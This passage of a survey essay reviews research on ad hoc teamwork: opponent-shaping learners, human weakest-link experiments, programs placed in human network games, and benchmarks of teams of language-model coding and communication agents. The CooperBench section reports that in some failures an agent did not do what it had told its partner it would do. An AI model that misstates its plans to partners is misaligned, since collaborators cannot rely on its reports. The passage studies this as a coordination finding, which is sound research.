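φ_j ← φ_j + α ∂J_j/∂φ_j

where α is the size of the step. A LOLA agent i works out this step in advance and adjusts its own numbers to raise

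J_i(φ_i, φ_j + α ∂J_j/∂φ_j)

It therefore takes into account that its own behaviour affects what j learns.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. In each round, a player earns 2 if its co-player cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Both earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. The co-player cooperates with probability q. The shaper cooperates with probability p if the co-player cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Their average payoffs are

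co-player: 1 + q(2p − 1)

shaper: 1 + q(2 − p)

The co-player learns to cooperate more whenever p is above 1/2. A naive learner in the shaper's place would see only that raising p lowers its own payoff, so it would reduce p until the co-player stopped cooperating. A LOLA agent replaces q with q + α(2p − 1), the co-player's value after its next step. The effect on its payoff of a small increase in p is then

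α(5 − 4p) − q

If q = 0.2, p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, this is +0.1, so the LOLA agent raises p and the co-player starts learning to cooperate. A naive learner in the same position would calculate −0.2 and lower p.

The LOLA agent looks only one step ahead, so it can choose an update that would undermine cooperation later. If q has risen to 0.9, for example, the same formula gives −0.6, and the agent lowers p again. The agent also needs the co-player's parameters and learning rule. With four co-players, it would have to predict four updates, each of which depends on everyone's current policy.

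### Learning from a whole series of games: SHAPER

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, present a method that doesn't need to calculate the co-player's update. SHAPER treats a long series of games against a learner as one task, called a *trial*:

1. A new co-player joins, and the shaper starts with an empty memory.
2. They play one episode. The co-player then updates its policy, while the shaper keeps its memory and leaves its network unchanged.
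3. They repeat this for the rest of the trial.
4. The program adjusts the shaper's network to increase its total reward over the trial.

The shaper can therefore learn to give up reward in early episodes if the co-player's later behaviour makes up for it. Its memory lets it respond to the co-player's last few moves within an episode and see how the co-player is learning across episodes. Without this memory, a shaper playing rock-paper-scissors would have to choose at random, because the co-player would learn to beat any other fixed strategy.

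Influencing a learner does not always benefit both players. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, a shaper that sets p to 0.6 still gives the co-player a reason to cooperate. If the co-player always cooperates, it earns 1.2 per round and the shaper earns 2.4, which researchers call *extortion*.

Khan and colleagues found both kinds of outcome in tests with one co-player. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating takes a series of moves, the shaper averaged 22.4 and its co-player 21.5, while agents in games without a shaper averaged 5.6 to 7.0. In a coin-collecting game, the shaper averaged 4.6 and its co-player −3.4.

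### From three to five players

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested how shaping changes with the number of players. They ran four games with three, four and five players. Each trial had 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds, and in each round every player chose to cooperate or defect. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** A player gains 2 for each co-player who cooperates and 1 for defecting itself.
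- **Snowdrift.** Everyone benefits if at least one player clears the snow. Those who help share a fixed cost. A player who expects nobody else to help does better to clear the snow alone than to leave the road blocked.
- **Tragedy of the commons.** Each cooperator pays 3, and everyone receives 5 if enough players cooperate.
- **Stag hunt.** Each hunter pays 3. If enough players hunt, everyone receives 6 times the share of players who hunted.

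Souly and colleagues first put one shaper among naive learners. They compared SHAPER and LOLA by the total payoff of all the players, with a group of only naive learners as the baseline. SHAPER usually produced a higher total than LOLA. Both methods generally beat the baseline in the smaller games, but their advantage shrank as players were added and disappeared in many of the larger games.

SHAPER exploited its co-players in every game with three players, but with four or five it sometimes did no better than they did. It struggled most in the tragedy of the commons and the stag hunt, where most of the players have to cooperate. When it couldn't exploit the others, it sometimes accepted a lower payoff to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone.

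Shaping may get harder with more co-players because each action has to influence several learners at once. In a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, a shaper cannot cooperate with one co-player and defect against another. Suppose the shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of co-players who cooperated in the previous round. With n players in total, a co-player who starts cooperating gives up 1 point but raises this probability by 1/(n − 1), which is worth 2/(n − 1) points to that co-player. Overall, the co-player gains 1 point with two players, breaks even with three and loses 0.5 points with five.

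The shaper could instead cooperate only when all the others did. A co-player's choice would then affect the shaper's only if every other co-player cooperated. A co-player gains 1 point by cooperating in a two-player game, but only 2 × 0.8³ − 1 = 0.02 points in a five-player game if the other three co-players each cooperate 80% of the time. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why five players can have an easier task than four

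In the tragedy of the commons, cooperation succeeds only if at least two of three players cooperate, three of four, or three of five. Souly and colleagues point out that players choosing at random reach this threshold 31% of the time in a game of four (5 of the 16 possible combinations of choices) and 50% of the time in a game of five (16 of 32). Learners who are still exploring are therefore more likely to discover the benefits of cooperation with five players than with four.

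| Players | Cooperators needed | Threshold reached by random choices | Threshold reached if each player cooperates 10% of the time | Chance that one player's choice is decisive when the others choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 2.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 0.4% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 0.9% | 37.5% |

Naive learners may stop cooperating even if they often reach the threshold at first. A player who cooperates always gives up 3 points, but gains 5 by doing so only if the group would otherwise miss the threshold. When the others choose at random, cooperating therefore lowers a player's score by an average of 0.5 points in a three-player game and about 1.1 in a four- or five-player game. In all these games, each player learns to defect, and the threshold soon becomes hard to reach.

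The stag hunt results for four players are harder to interpret because the paper gives two rules for a successful hunt. Its main text requires more than half of the players to hunt, or three out of four, but the formula in its appendix requires only two. Random choices would satisfy the stricter rule 31% of the time and the looser one 69% of the time. Under the looser rule, two hunters would each get a net payoff of zero. The two rules agree for three and five players.

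### Several shapers in one game

Souly and colleagues also varied the number of shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When most players were shapers, they exploited the few remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. In snowdrift, where only one player has to clear the snow, adding shapers raised the total because it made it easier to settle which naive learner would do it.

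Extra shapers did not raise the total payoff in the tragedy of the commons or the stag hunt. In the three-player games, two shapers coordinated. One cooperated with the naive learner, and the other defected and shared the benefit. This coordination failed when there were more players or more shapers.

The shapers in each group had trained together. The training program tested 100 groups at a time and used the most successful to create the next generation, without mixing members of different groups. The shapers still failed to coordinate in the larger games, so shapers from different developers might do worse. Training also takes many rounds. A trial has 100,000, so testing 100 groups takes at least ten million before the program can improve any of them.

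### What changes when the team shares one payoff

All four of Souly and colleagues' games are mixed-motive, so the results do not transfer directly to ad hoc teams. If everyone receives the same payoff, a shaper gains nothing by exploiting a partner.

If the five players in the tragedy of the commons all received the group's total payoff, naive learners would start to cooperate without a shaper. When the others choose at random, cooperating would still subtract 3 from the total, but it would add 25 in the 37.5% of cases where it is decisive, for an average net gain of about 6.4.

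The players would still need to coordinate. If all five were defecting, the first player to switch to cooperating would lower the total from 0 to −3, and the second would lower it to −6. The total would rise, to 16, only when a third player switched. A team of learners could therefore still get stuck, and an agent that could influence several partners at once might help. The best outcome also has exactly three cooperators, so the team would have to agree on which three cooperate.

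### Shaping all the co-players with one formula

A recent method, Advantage Alignment, avoids predicting each co-player's next update. An action's *advantage*, A, is how much more reward a player can expect from that action than from its usual behaviour. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains, Duque and colleagues showed that an agent can shape its co-players by replacing its own advantage with

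A_i(now) + βγ Σ_(j≠i) [A_i(past)] × A_j(now)

Here A_i(past) is a sum of agent i's past advantages, weighted towards recent ones, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The agent favours actions that help its co-players if it has done better than expected, and actions that hurt them if it has done worse.

Suppose an action leaves the agent worse off by 1 and each co-player better off by 1, the past sum is 2, and βγ is 0.5. The modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0 in a two-player game and −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 3 in a five-player game, so the agent has a much stronger incentive to help in the larger game.

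The formula works for any number of players, and the 2026 paper describes the method as suitable for more than two. But A_i(past) is the same for every co-player, so the agent treats those who helped it the same as those who did not. This resembles the problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where one action has to reward or punish everyone at once.

### Inferring co-players during the game

LOLA assumes that its co-player follows a particular learning rule, and its predictions become inconsistent if the co-player is also trying to shape it. SHAPER needs co-players that learn quickly while its own network stays fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed both requirements for agents playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs.

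Their agents use *sequence models*, neural networks that process everything that has happened in the game so far. These can adapt *in context*, changing their behaviour as they see more of the game while their weights stay fixed. Each game lasts 100 rounds. Half of an agent's training games are against another learning agent. The rest are against simple opponents defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces.

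Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the sequence model also learns to predict the rest of the game. The agent uses the model to simulate what might follow each action, favours the actions with the best simulated outcomes, and retrains the model on the games it then plays. With both methods, pairs of learning agents ended up cooperating across ten random seeds.

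Surprisingly, the agents learned to defect if they were told who their opponent was. They also defected if they trained only with another learning agent. Weis and colleagues explain this with a series of experiments:

1. An agent trained only with the simple opponents learned to work out each one's strategy and respond to it within a single game.
2. A new agent trained against this one learned to extort it, because it adapted so readily.
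3. Two extorting agents trained against each other both became more cooperative.

An agent that is told who its opponent is doesn't need to adapt during the game, so other agents can't influence it through its adaptation. In mixed training, each learning agent adapts within a game and also learns, over many games, to influence other agents that adapt.

These experiments had only two players, with partly conflicting interests. Teammates who share a payoff can't gain by extorting each other, so this route to cooperation may not apply to them. The simple opponents would also need more than five probabilities in a larger game. With five players, an opponent that responds to exactly who cooperated in the previous round needs 33, and one that responds only to its own last move and the number of others who cooperated needs 11.

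*CooT* (2025) applies in-context adaptation to cooperation. Its agent responds to a record of recent play with its partner instead of choosing from a library of policies. In a two-player Overcooked kitchen, it scored 38.3 with unfamiliar partners, and PLASTIC scored 19.4. The paper suggests that PLASTIC did worse because its library did not cover the new partners' behaviour well.

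## Experiments with groups of people

The learners in these simulations follow rules that a programmer wrote. People also adapt to one another, though nobody knows exactly how, and economists have watched them do it by running the same laboratory games with different numbers of players.

### The weakest-link game

Suppose several people are each writing one section of a report, and they can't deliver it until the slowest has finished. They would all like to finish early, but anyone who hurries while a colleague dawdles has hurried for nothing. The weakest-link game, or minimum-effort game, has this structure. In the version run by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, the players simultaneously choose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. Each then earns, in dollars,

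0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

If everyone chooses 7, they each earn $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, they each earn $0.70. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 earns only $0.10, while the player who chose 1 still earns $0.70. The game is therefore not quite a common-interest game, but all the players prefer the outcome in which everyone chooses 7. Any outcome in which they all choose the same number is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone raises their number by one spends 10 cents and gains nothing, and a player who alone lowers it by one saves 10 cents but loses 20.

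A player who expects the others to choose either 7 or 1 should choose 7 if there is more than an even chance that all of them will. That chance shrinks quickly as players are added. If each of the others independently chooses 7 with probability 0.9, these are the results:

| Players | Chance that all the others choose 7 | Expected payoff from 7 | Payoff from 1 | How reliable each other player must be for 7 to pay as well as 1 |
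|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | $1.18 | $0.70 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.81 | $1.07 | $0.70 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.39 | $0.56 | $0.70 | 93% |
| 15 | 0.23 | $0.37 | $0.70 | 95% |

In a group of ten, the cautious choice is better even though each partner is as reliable as the single partner in a pair.

### Large groups and fixed pairs

Van Huyck and colleagues tested groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University. After each round, the students usually learned only the lowest effort anyone in their group had chosen. Their first choices varied widely, but 72% of the students came down to an effort of 1 within ten rounds (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). In all seven groups, the minimum was 1 in every round after the third (Weber, 2006, *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*).

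The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7, 84% chose it in the first round and 96% did by the fifth. The experimenters then restored the cost of effort, and 84% of the students dropped to 1 within five rounds, despite their recent experience of high effort.

Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the students reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, and 12 of the 14 pairs settled on it. Effort varied with no clear trend when the experimenters drew new pairs every round.

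The difference between these two kinds of pair suggests that a small group is not enough by itself. In a fixed pair, one player can choose 7, accept a loss for a round or two, and wait for the other to follow, much as the leader does in Stone and colleagues' game with one follower. If partners change every round, that patience benefits someone else. In a group of 15, a player who chooses 7 alone does not change the minimum. Van Huyck and colleagues announced everyone's choices in some sessions, which would have made such a choice visible, but this seems to have made little difference.

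Weber combined van Huyck and colleagues' results with those of several later experiments that used similar games. These are the minimum efforts in the fifth round:

| Group size | Groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Full success drops most from two players to three. Some rows are based on very few groups, and the experiments differed in their details, but full success falls throughout as groups get larger.

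### An explanation from adaptive learning

Crawford (1995), in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, explains these patterns with a model of how players learn from round to round. In the version that Weber uses, each player's next choice is

(1 − β) × (own last choice) + β × (last minimum) + error

rounded to a whole number. β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far players move towards the minimum. If β is 0.5, someone who chose 7 when the minimum was 4 aims for 5.5 in the next round. The errors average zero, represent the players' uncertainty about one another, and shrink with experience.

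Players in this model behave the same way in groups of any size, but large groups do worse for two reasons. Their minimum starts lower, because the lowest of many first choices is usually lower than the lowest of a few. If one person in five starts at 4 or below, 36% of pairs will include such a person, compared with 96% of groups of 15. Their minimum also falls faster, because each round's minimum reflects the lowest error in the group. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one effort level, the lowest of two errors averages 0.56 levels below zero, and the lowest of 15 averages 1.74 levels below. Everyone then moves towards the new minimum, and the next round starts from there.

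The model also explains why group size does not do the same harm under other payoff rules. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran a second game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Groups of nine settled at or near their first median and stayed there. One person's low choice barely moves a median, and errors above and below it tend to cancel out.

The outcome also depends on how many people's effort counts in one game, not on the size of the population. Crawford's 1991 paper shows this with a simpler game that has two effort levels, where a player earns twice the minimum effort minus their own. High effort earns 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, and low effort always earns 1. If members of a large population meet in random pairs, high effort is the better choice as long as more than half of them choose it, so a few low choices die out. If the whole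 population plays a single game, one low choice makes low effort better for everybody. In terms of Young's model of conventions, a single mistake can then move the population from high effort to low, but moving it back requires nearly everyone to make a mistake at once.

This reasoning also applies to artificial agents. If learners start with varied choices and move towards the lowest, their effort will fall further in a larger group. But the size at which groups fail depends on the first choices, which programs may make differently from people. Ten copies of one program could all start at 7 and stay there, while programs from ten developers might start further apart than students do.

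### Large groups that started small

Real organisations often coordinate well with far more than 15 members. Weber suggests that many can do so because they began small. A pair can settle on high effort, and newcomers who know the group's record can expect that effort to continue.

He tested this with students in groups of 12, using van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs less 40 cents. The best outcome therefore paid $0.90, and a player who chose 7 could lose up to $0.30. There were three kinds of session:

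- In five sessions, all 12 students played together from the start, for 12 rounds.
- In nine sessions, two students played several rounds first, and the others joined over time, nearly always one by one. The newcomers had watched every earlier minimum, and everyone knew that they had.
- In three sessions, the group grew in the same way, but the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing of the earlier rounds.

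The minimum fell to 1 in every group that started with 12 members. Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the record, three still had a minimum of 7 for at least two rounds after reaching full size, and two more held a minimum of at least 3. The other four ended at 1. In all three groups with uninformed newcomers, the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each of these groups chose less than 7 in their first round, so the fall was not due to one stubborn person.

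In Weber's model, an informed newcomer has the same first impulse as anyone else but adjusts it towards the last minimum. If β is 0.5, someone who would otherwise choose 5 chooses 6 after seeing a minimum of 7. An uninformed newcomer chooses 5, and everyone else becomes less certain too because they know this might happen. Growing the group slowly therefore helps only when it keeps uncertainty low.

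The evidence for growth is only suggestive. The 12 people in a session affect one another's choices, so each session should cautiously be counted as one observation. Weber's comparison of minimums then gives one-sided p-values of about 0.1 against groups that started large and 0.07 against groups with uninformed newcomers. Growth was risky even with informed newcomers. Across all the growing groups, 24 of the 34 falls in the minimum came in a round when somebody joined. Members of one group seem to have learned that the minimum dropped by 1 whenever the group grew, and some began to lower their choices in advance.

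The speed of growth may also matter. In another experiment, Weber let student managers decide when to add people. All four added them too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two started again and added people more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7.

These results suggest that type inference leaves out knowledge that is useful to an ad hoc agent joining an open team. The newcomers did not know how any individual member behaved, but they knew what the team had achieved, and the team knew that the newcomers knew this. An agent that had privately worked out its partners' habits would lack this shared knowledge, so its partners could still doubt what it would do.

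### Choosing whom to work with

Groups can also succeed at full size from the start if their members may choose their partners. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let people in a weakest-link game decide whom to interact with, and large groups reached the efficient outcome. Players who chose high effort could exclude those who chose low effort, which gave the excluded players a reason to raise theirs. In the standard game, players can respond to low effort only by lowering their own, which hurts everybody.

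Programs can help people make such choices. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, studied 1,024 people in 64 networks who played a public-goods game, where each player can pay to benefit others. Cooperation usually declines over time in such games, but when programs using only local knowledge intervened in the choice of partners, it rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. However, a search robot that has to work with whichever robots are already in the building can use neither approach.

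### Simple programs among people

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers placed programs in the group as ordinary players. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), 20 players each held a position in a network and could choose green, orange or purple at any time. The group had five minutes to reach a state in which no two linked players had the same colour. Players saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours, and they earned more the sooner the group succeeded.

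A group can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. If either changes colour, they will clash with someone else, so neither has a reason to change, even if the network as a whole has a solution. Like Agmon and Stone's two followers, the players can't improve the outcome by each seeking an individual gain. Someone has to make a move that looks useless or harmful, so that the conflict shifts to a place where it can be solved.

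Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the 20 people with programs and did not tell the others. Every 1.5 seconds, each program changed its colour only if this would reduce conflicts with its neighbours. Some programs instead picked a colour at random in 10% or 30% of these decisions. The programs occupied the three points with the most neighbours, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random. The experiment had 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of position and rate of random choice (0%, 10% or 30%), and 30 sessions with people only.

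Groups made up only of people solved 20 of their 30 networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. Mixed groups whose programs had 10% noise and central positions solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds. Of the nine combinations tested, only this one differed significantly from people alone (p = 0.015). If none of the programs had any effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce a p-value this low about 13% of the time. A single test across all the conditions was also significant (p = 0.024), which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

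The records of play help to explain why noise and position both mattered. These were the effects of programs in central positions, compared with groups of people only:

| Random choices | Number of conflicts | Time spent in conflicts that no single player could resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fell | Rose |
| 10% | Fell | Fell |
| 30% | Rose | Fell |

Programs with no noise settled on a colour that made sense locally and kept it, and the people around them also became less inclined to experiment. Programs with 30% noise unsettled even people at the edge of the network. With 10% noise, people near the centre experimented more and people at the edge less, and persistent conflicts became shorter, even between people who had no link to a program. Programs at the edge had too few neighbours to have this effect on the group.

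The programs helped most in networks with few solutions. They also did about as well as a treatment in which three central points kept fixed colours taken from a known solution, although with 20 sessions per treatment, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Results were similar in a further test with 340 people who knew that some players were programs. However, the noisier the programs were, the less satisfied people were with the players around them.

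In N-agent ad hoc teamwork terms, the designers controlled three of the 20 agents. These three improved the team without identifying their teammates' types or predicting what they would learn. However, the researchers knew the network and could place them at its centre, an advantage an ad hoc agent may lack. The right amount of noise also depends on the task. In a weakest-link game, a player who chose an effort at random in 10% of rounds would repeatedly lower the minimum. The group always had 20 members, and Shirado and Christakis leave the effects of group size and the proportion of programs in it to future work.

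Letting group members communicate does not always help them coordinate. *Does communication help people coordinate?* reports on a network game in which 20 people tried to agree on one choice. They succeeded significantly more often when they could message everyone, but not when they could message only their neighbours. Weber notes that large groups find weakest-link games difficult even when their members can communicate.

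### Teams of people and AI systems

The programs in the colouring game followed a rule of a few lines. Experiments with more capable agents have mostly tested them with one person at a time, as Hu and colleagues did in Hanabi and Biswas and colleagues did in Overcooked. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, show how common this is. They reviewed 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams, from papers that appeared before April 2025:

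| Team | Studies | Largest team |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one AI system | 34 | 2 |
| One person, several AI systems only | 5 | 1 person and 7 AI systems |
| More than one person, in at least some sessions | 15 | 8 people and 1 AI system |

Twenty studies therefore had teams of three or more. Four of them, counted in the last row, tested both two people with one AI system and one person with two AI systems. This comparison can show the effect of a team's make-up but not of its size, because both teams have three members.

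In many of the larger teams, the AI system was an adviser. In the largest, six to eight students did management coursework with a system that answered their prompts. In another study, three or four people answered quiz questions while a system suggested answers. An adviser like this doesn't need to predict several people's next moves, so good results would be little evidence that it can handle the difficulties of ad hoc teamwork. Other studies come closer to testing this. In one, two people and an AI system played as teammates in the car-football game Rocket League, all in the same role. In another, an AI navigator flew reconnaissance missions with a human pilot and a human photographer.

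Hughes and Habli sort the studies by how team members depend on one another, who leads and how members communicate, and they warn that findings from one kind of team may not apply to another. They use "ad hoc" more broadly than research on ad hoc teamwork does, to describe any team that forms for a single task and then disbands, even if its members have trained together.

None of the 54 studies in the review combined several people with several AI systems in the same team. However, the review includes only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant in their title or keywords, so it misses relevant experiments that use other terms. One of these is the colouring game, which put 17 people together with three programs.

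## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent can ask its partners what they intend to do, unlike the programs in the colouring game, which could not explain themselves. Such an agent uses a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to decide what to write and which tools to use. Like Weis and colleagues' game players, it can adapt to a partner without retraining, but it can learn from the partner's words as well as its moves. For example, an agent that meets four strangers in a collapsed building could ask each one which rooms it plans to search.

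Many experiments with language-model agents use several copies of one model. The copies share habits, so a good result, like a high self-play score, is weak evidence of how well the agents would work with unfamiliar partners. Teams whose members use different models are closer to ad hoc teamwork.

### Pairs that can talk

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on 6-by-6 mazes. Each agent received a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree on every move. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route. The score was the fraction of the shortest route that the agents covered, so a pair that stopped two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route would score 0.75.

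For comparison, a single agent solved the mazes with both half-maps. Nearly every model did worse when it worked with a copy of itself. Each pair had the same information as the single agent, so the loss came from having to share it. Small models trained to imitate larger ones did especially badly.

Even copies of the same model can use conflicting conventions. In a conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave each position as row then column, and the other read it as column then row. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same either way, so the agents did not notice the mismatch.

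Davidson and colleagues also paired different models, which tests how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. These mixed pairs rarely did better than two copies of the stronger model, and their scores depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 started, it defined a coordinate system and asked for the squares it couldn't see, but when it went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

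It also helped to have o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took over. When o3 replaced one of two weak agents partway through, it helped less the longer the two had already talked. The maze experiments included no teams larger than two. In a larger team, one clear opening message could give everyone the same coordinates, but several agents might send different opening messages at the same moment.

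### Pairs that cannot talk

Hayler and colleagues used nine small games to test how agents play without conversation. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. She can also signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. Either player can also end the game early for a small reward.

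When Bob always guesses, the signal is worth more than the guaranteed 5 points only if he is more than 75% likely to read it correctly. Partners must be more reliable in a larger team, as in the weakest-link game. If three Bobs guessed independently and all had to be right, each would need to be about 91% likely to read the signal correctly.

When different models played together, their average scores were well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each described its own interpretation as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually paid to reveal the animal.

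Knowing that a partner is a copy did not help either. GPT-5.2 paid to reveal the animal about 75% of the time at first, but about 5% when the instructions said that Bob was an identical model. It then turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the signal. Even with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine games.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents a short text telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments. In the cat and dog game, the agents now consistently chose the safe option. Failures became rarer in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, the text made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention during play. Developers must also agree on the text in advance.

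Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safe option more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. When the models wrote their strategies as code, many matched signals to animals in alphabetical order. That order depends on the language, since dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*) in German but after it in English.

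### How success changes with the number of agents

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same program. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other. They succeeded only if their changes could be merged and the result passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. Both models are now several generations old, so current agents may do better.

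Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents were good at agreeing on who would edit which lines but worse at agreeing on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plan, but the other worked as if the planned code would not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. Asking strangers about their intentions therefore replaces type inference only if they answer accurately and the ego agent uses the answers.

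In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent brings another feature, as in the main benchmark, because more code has to work. If each agent's part succeeded independently, a 68.6% success rate for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed decline was steeper, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

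Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested much larger groups. Each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. The tasks included electing one leader, agreeing on a number, and a version of the colouring problem that Shirado and Christakis gave to people. With 4 to 16 agents, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems. In a separate test of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 20 to 100 agents, success fell steadily as the groups grew, to near zero at 100.

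The scoring explains part of this fall, because one wrong answer made the whole network fail. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of answering correctly, a network of four would succeed 89% of the time and a network of 100 only 5% of the time. The conversations also showed coordination problems. Some agents never told their neighbours which strategy they were following, and others agreed on one too late to carry it out. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, even when it was wrong.

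Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams more fairly by giving both the same total amount of computation. They tested nine models on up to six sets of tasks. In some teams one agent directed the rest, in others the agents debated as equals, and in others they worked separately.

The effect of teamwork depended on the task. In financial research, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent (0.631 against 0.349). The team could look into news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on Minecraft, agents working separately scored 70.0% lower than a single agent (0.170 against 0.568). Crafting an object may take only three steps, each dependent on the one before, so there was little work to divide among agents. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the difference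 between teams and single agents was close to zero.

Teams also had less computation for each turn. Each attempt used about 4,800 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, which left about 670 tokens per turn, while a team with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns, which left about 170.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine for two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven when its agents debated as equals, and gained little beyond five when one agent directed the others. These results fit their most reliable finding, that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. The gains typically disappeared once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time.

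The three studies differ in several ways that affect what they show about team size:

| Study | Number of agents | Same total computation? | Coordinator? | Different models in one team? | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | 2 to 4 | No | No | No | Fell from 68.6% to 30.0% |
| Grötschla and colleagues | 4 to 100 | No | No | No | Fell to near zero at 100 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 9 | Yes | In some teams | Only in separate tests | Rose, then levelled off or fell |

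*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) counted the tokens used by teams of agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. These token counts do not show which team size produced the best applications.

### Teams with different members

The main comparisons of team size used copies of one model, so they test whether many agents can work together, not whether an agent can work with strangers. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the second question in separate tests that mixed models in a web research task. When the agents debated as equals, a mixture of strong and weak OpenAI models scored 0.53, compared with 0.50 for strong models alone. The mixture scored 0.47 compared with 0.37 for Anthropic's models, and 0.42 compared with 0.43 for Google's.

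The experiments also included 13 teams that mixed models from different companies. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and those that debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher. However, the designers told all the agents in advance how to debate and vote, or who would be in charge, whereas strangers would have to settle this themselves.

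In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people with language-model agents in a game where random pairs repeatedly described things to each other. The group settled on the people's way of describing things when it had few agents, and on the agents' way when it had many. With numbers in between, it had trouble agreeing at all. The make-up of a group can therefore matter as much as its size, and conventions may be hardest to form when neither side has a clear majority.

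### Agreement in large groups

Researchers have also studied whether copies of one model can agree when there is no right answer. De Marzo and Castellano (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, let each agent see the others' opinions and choose between two options. Let m be the share of agents who favour option A minus the share who favour B. The probability that an agent then chooses A is approximately

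P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

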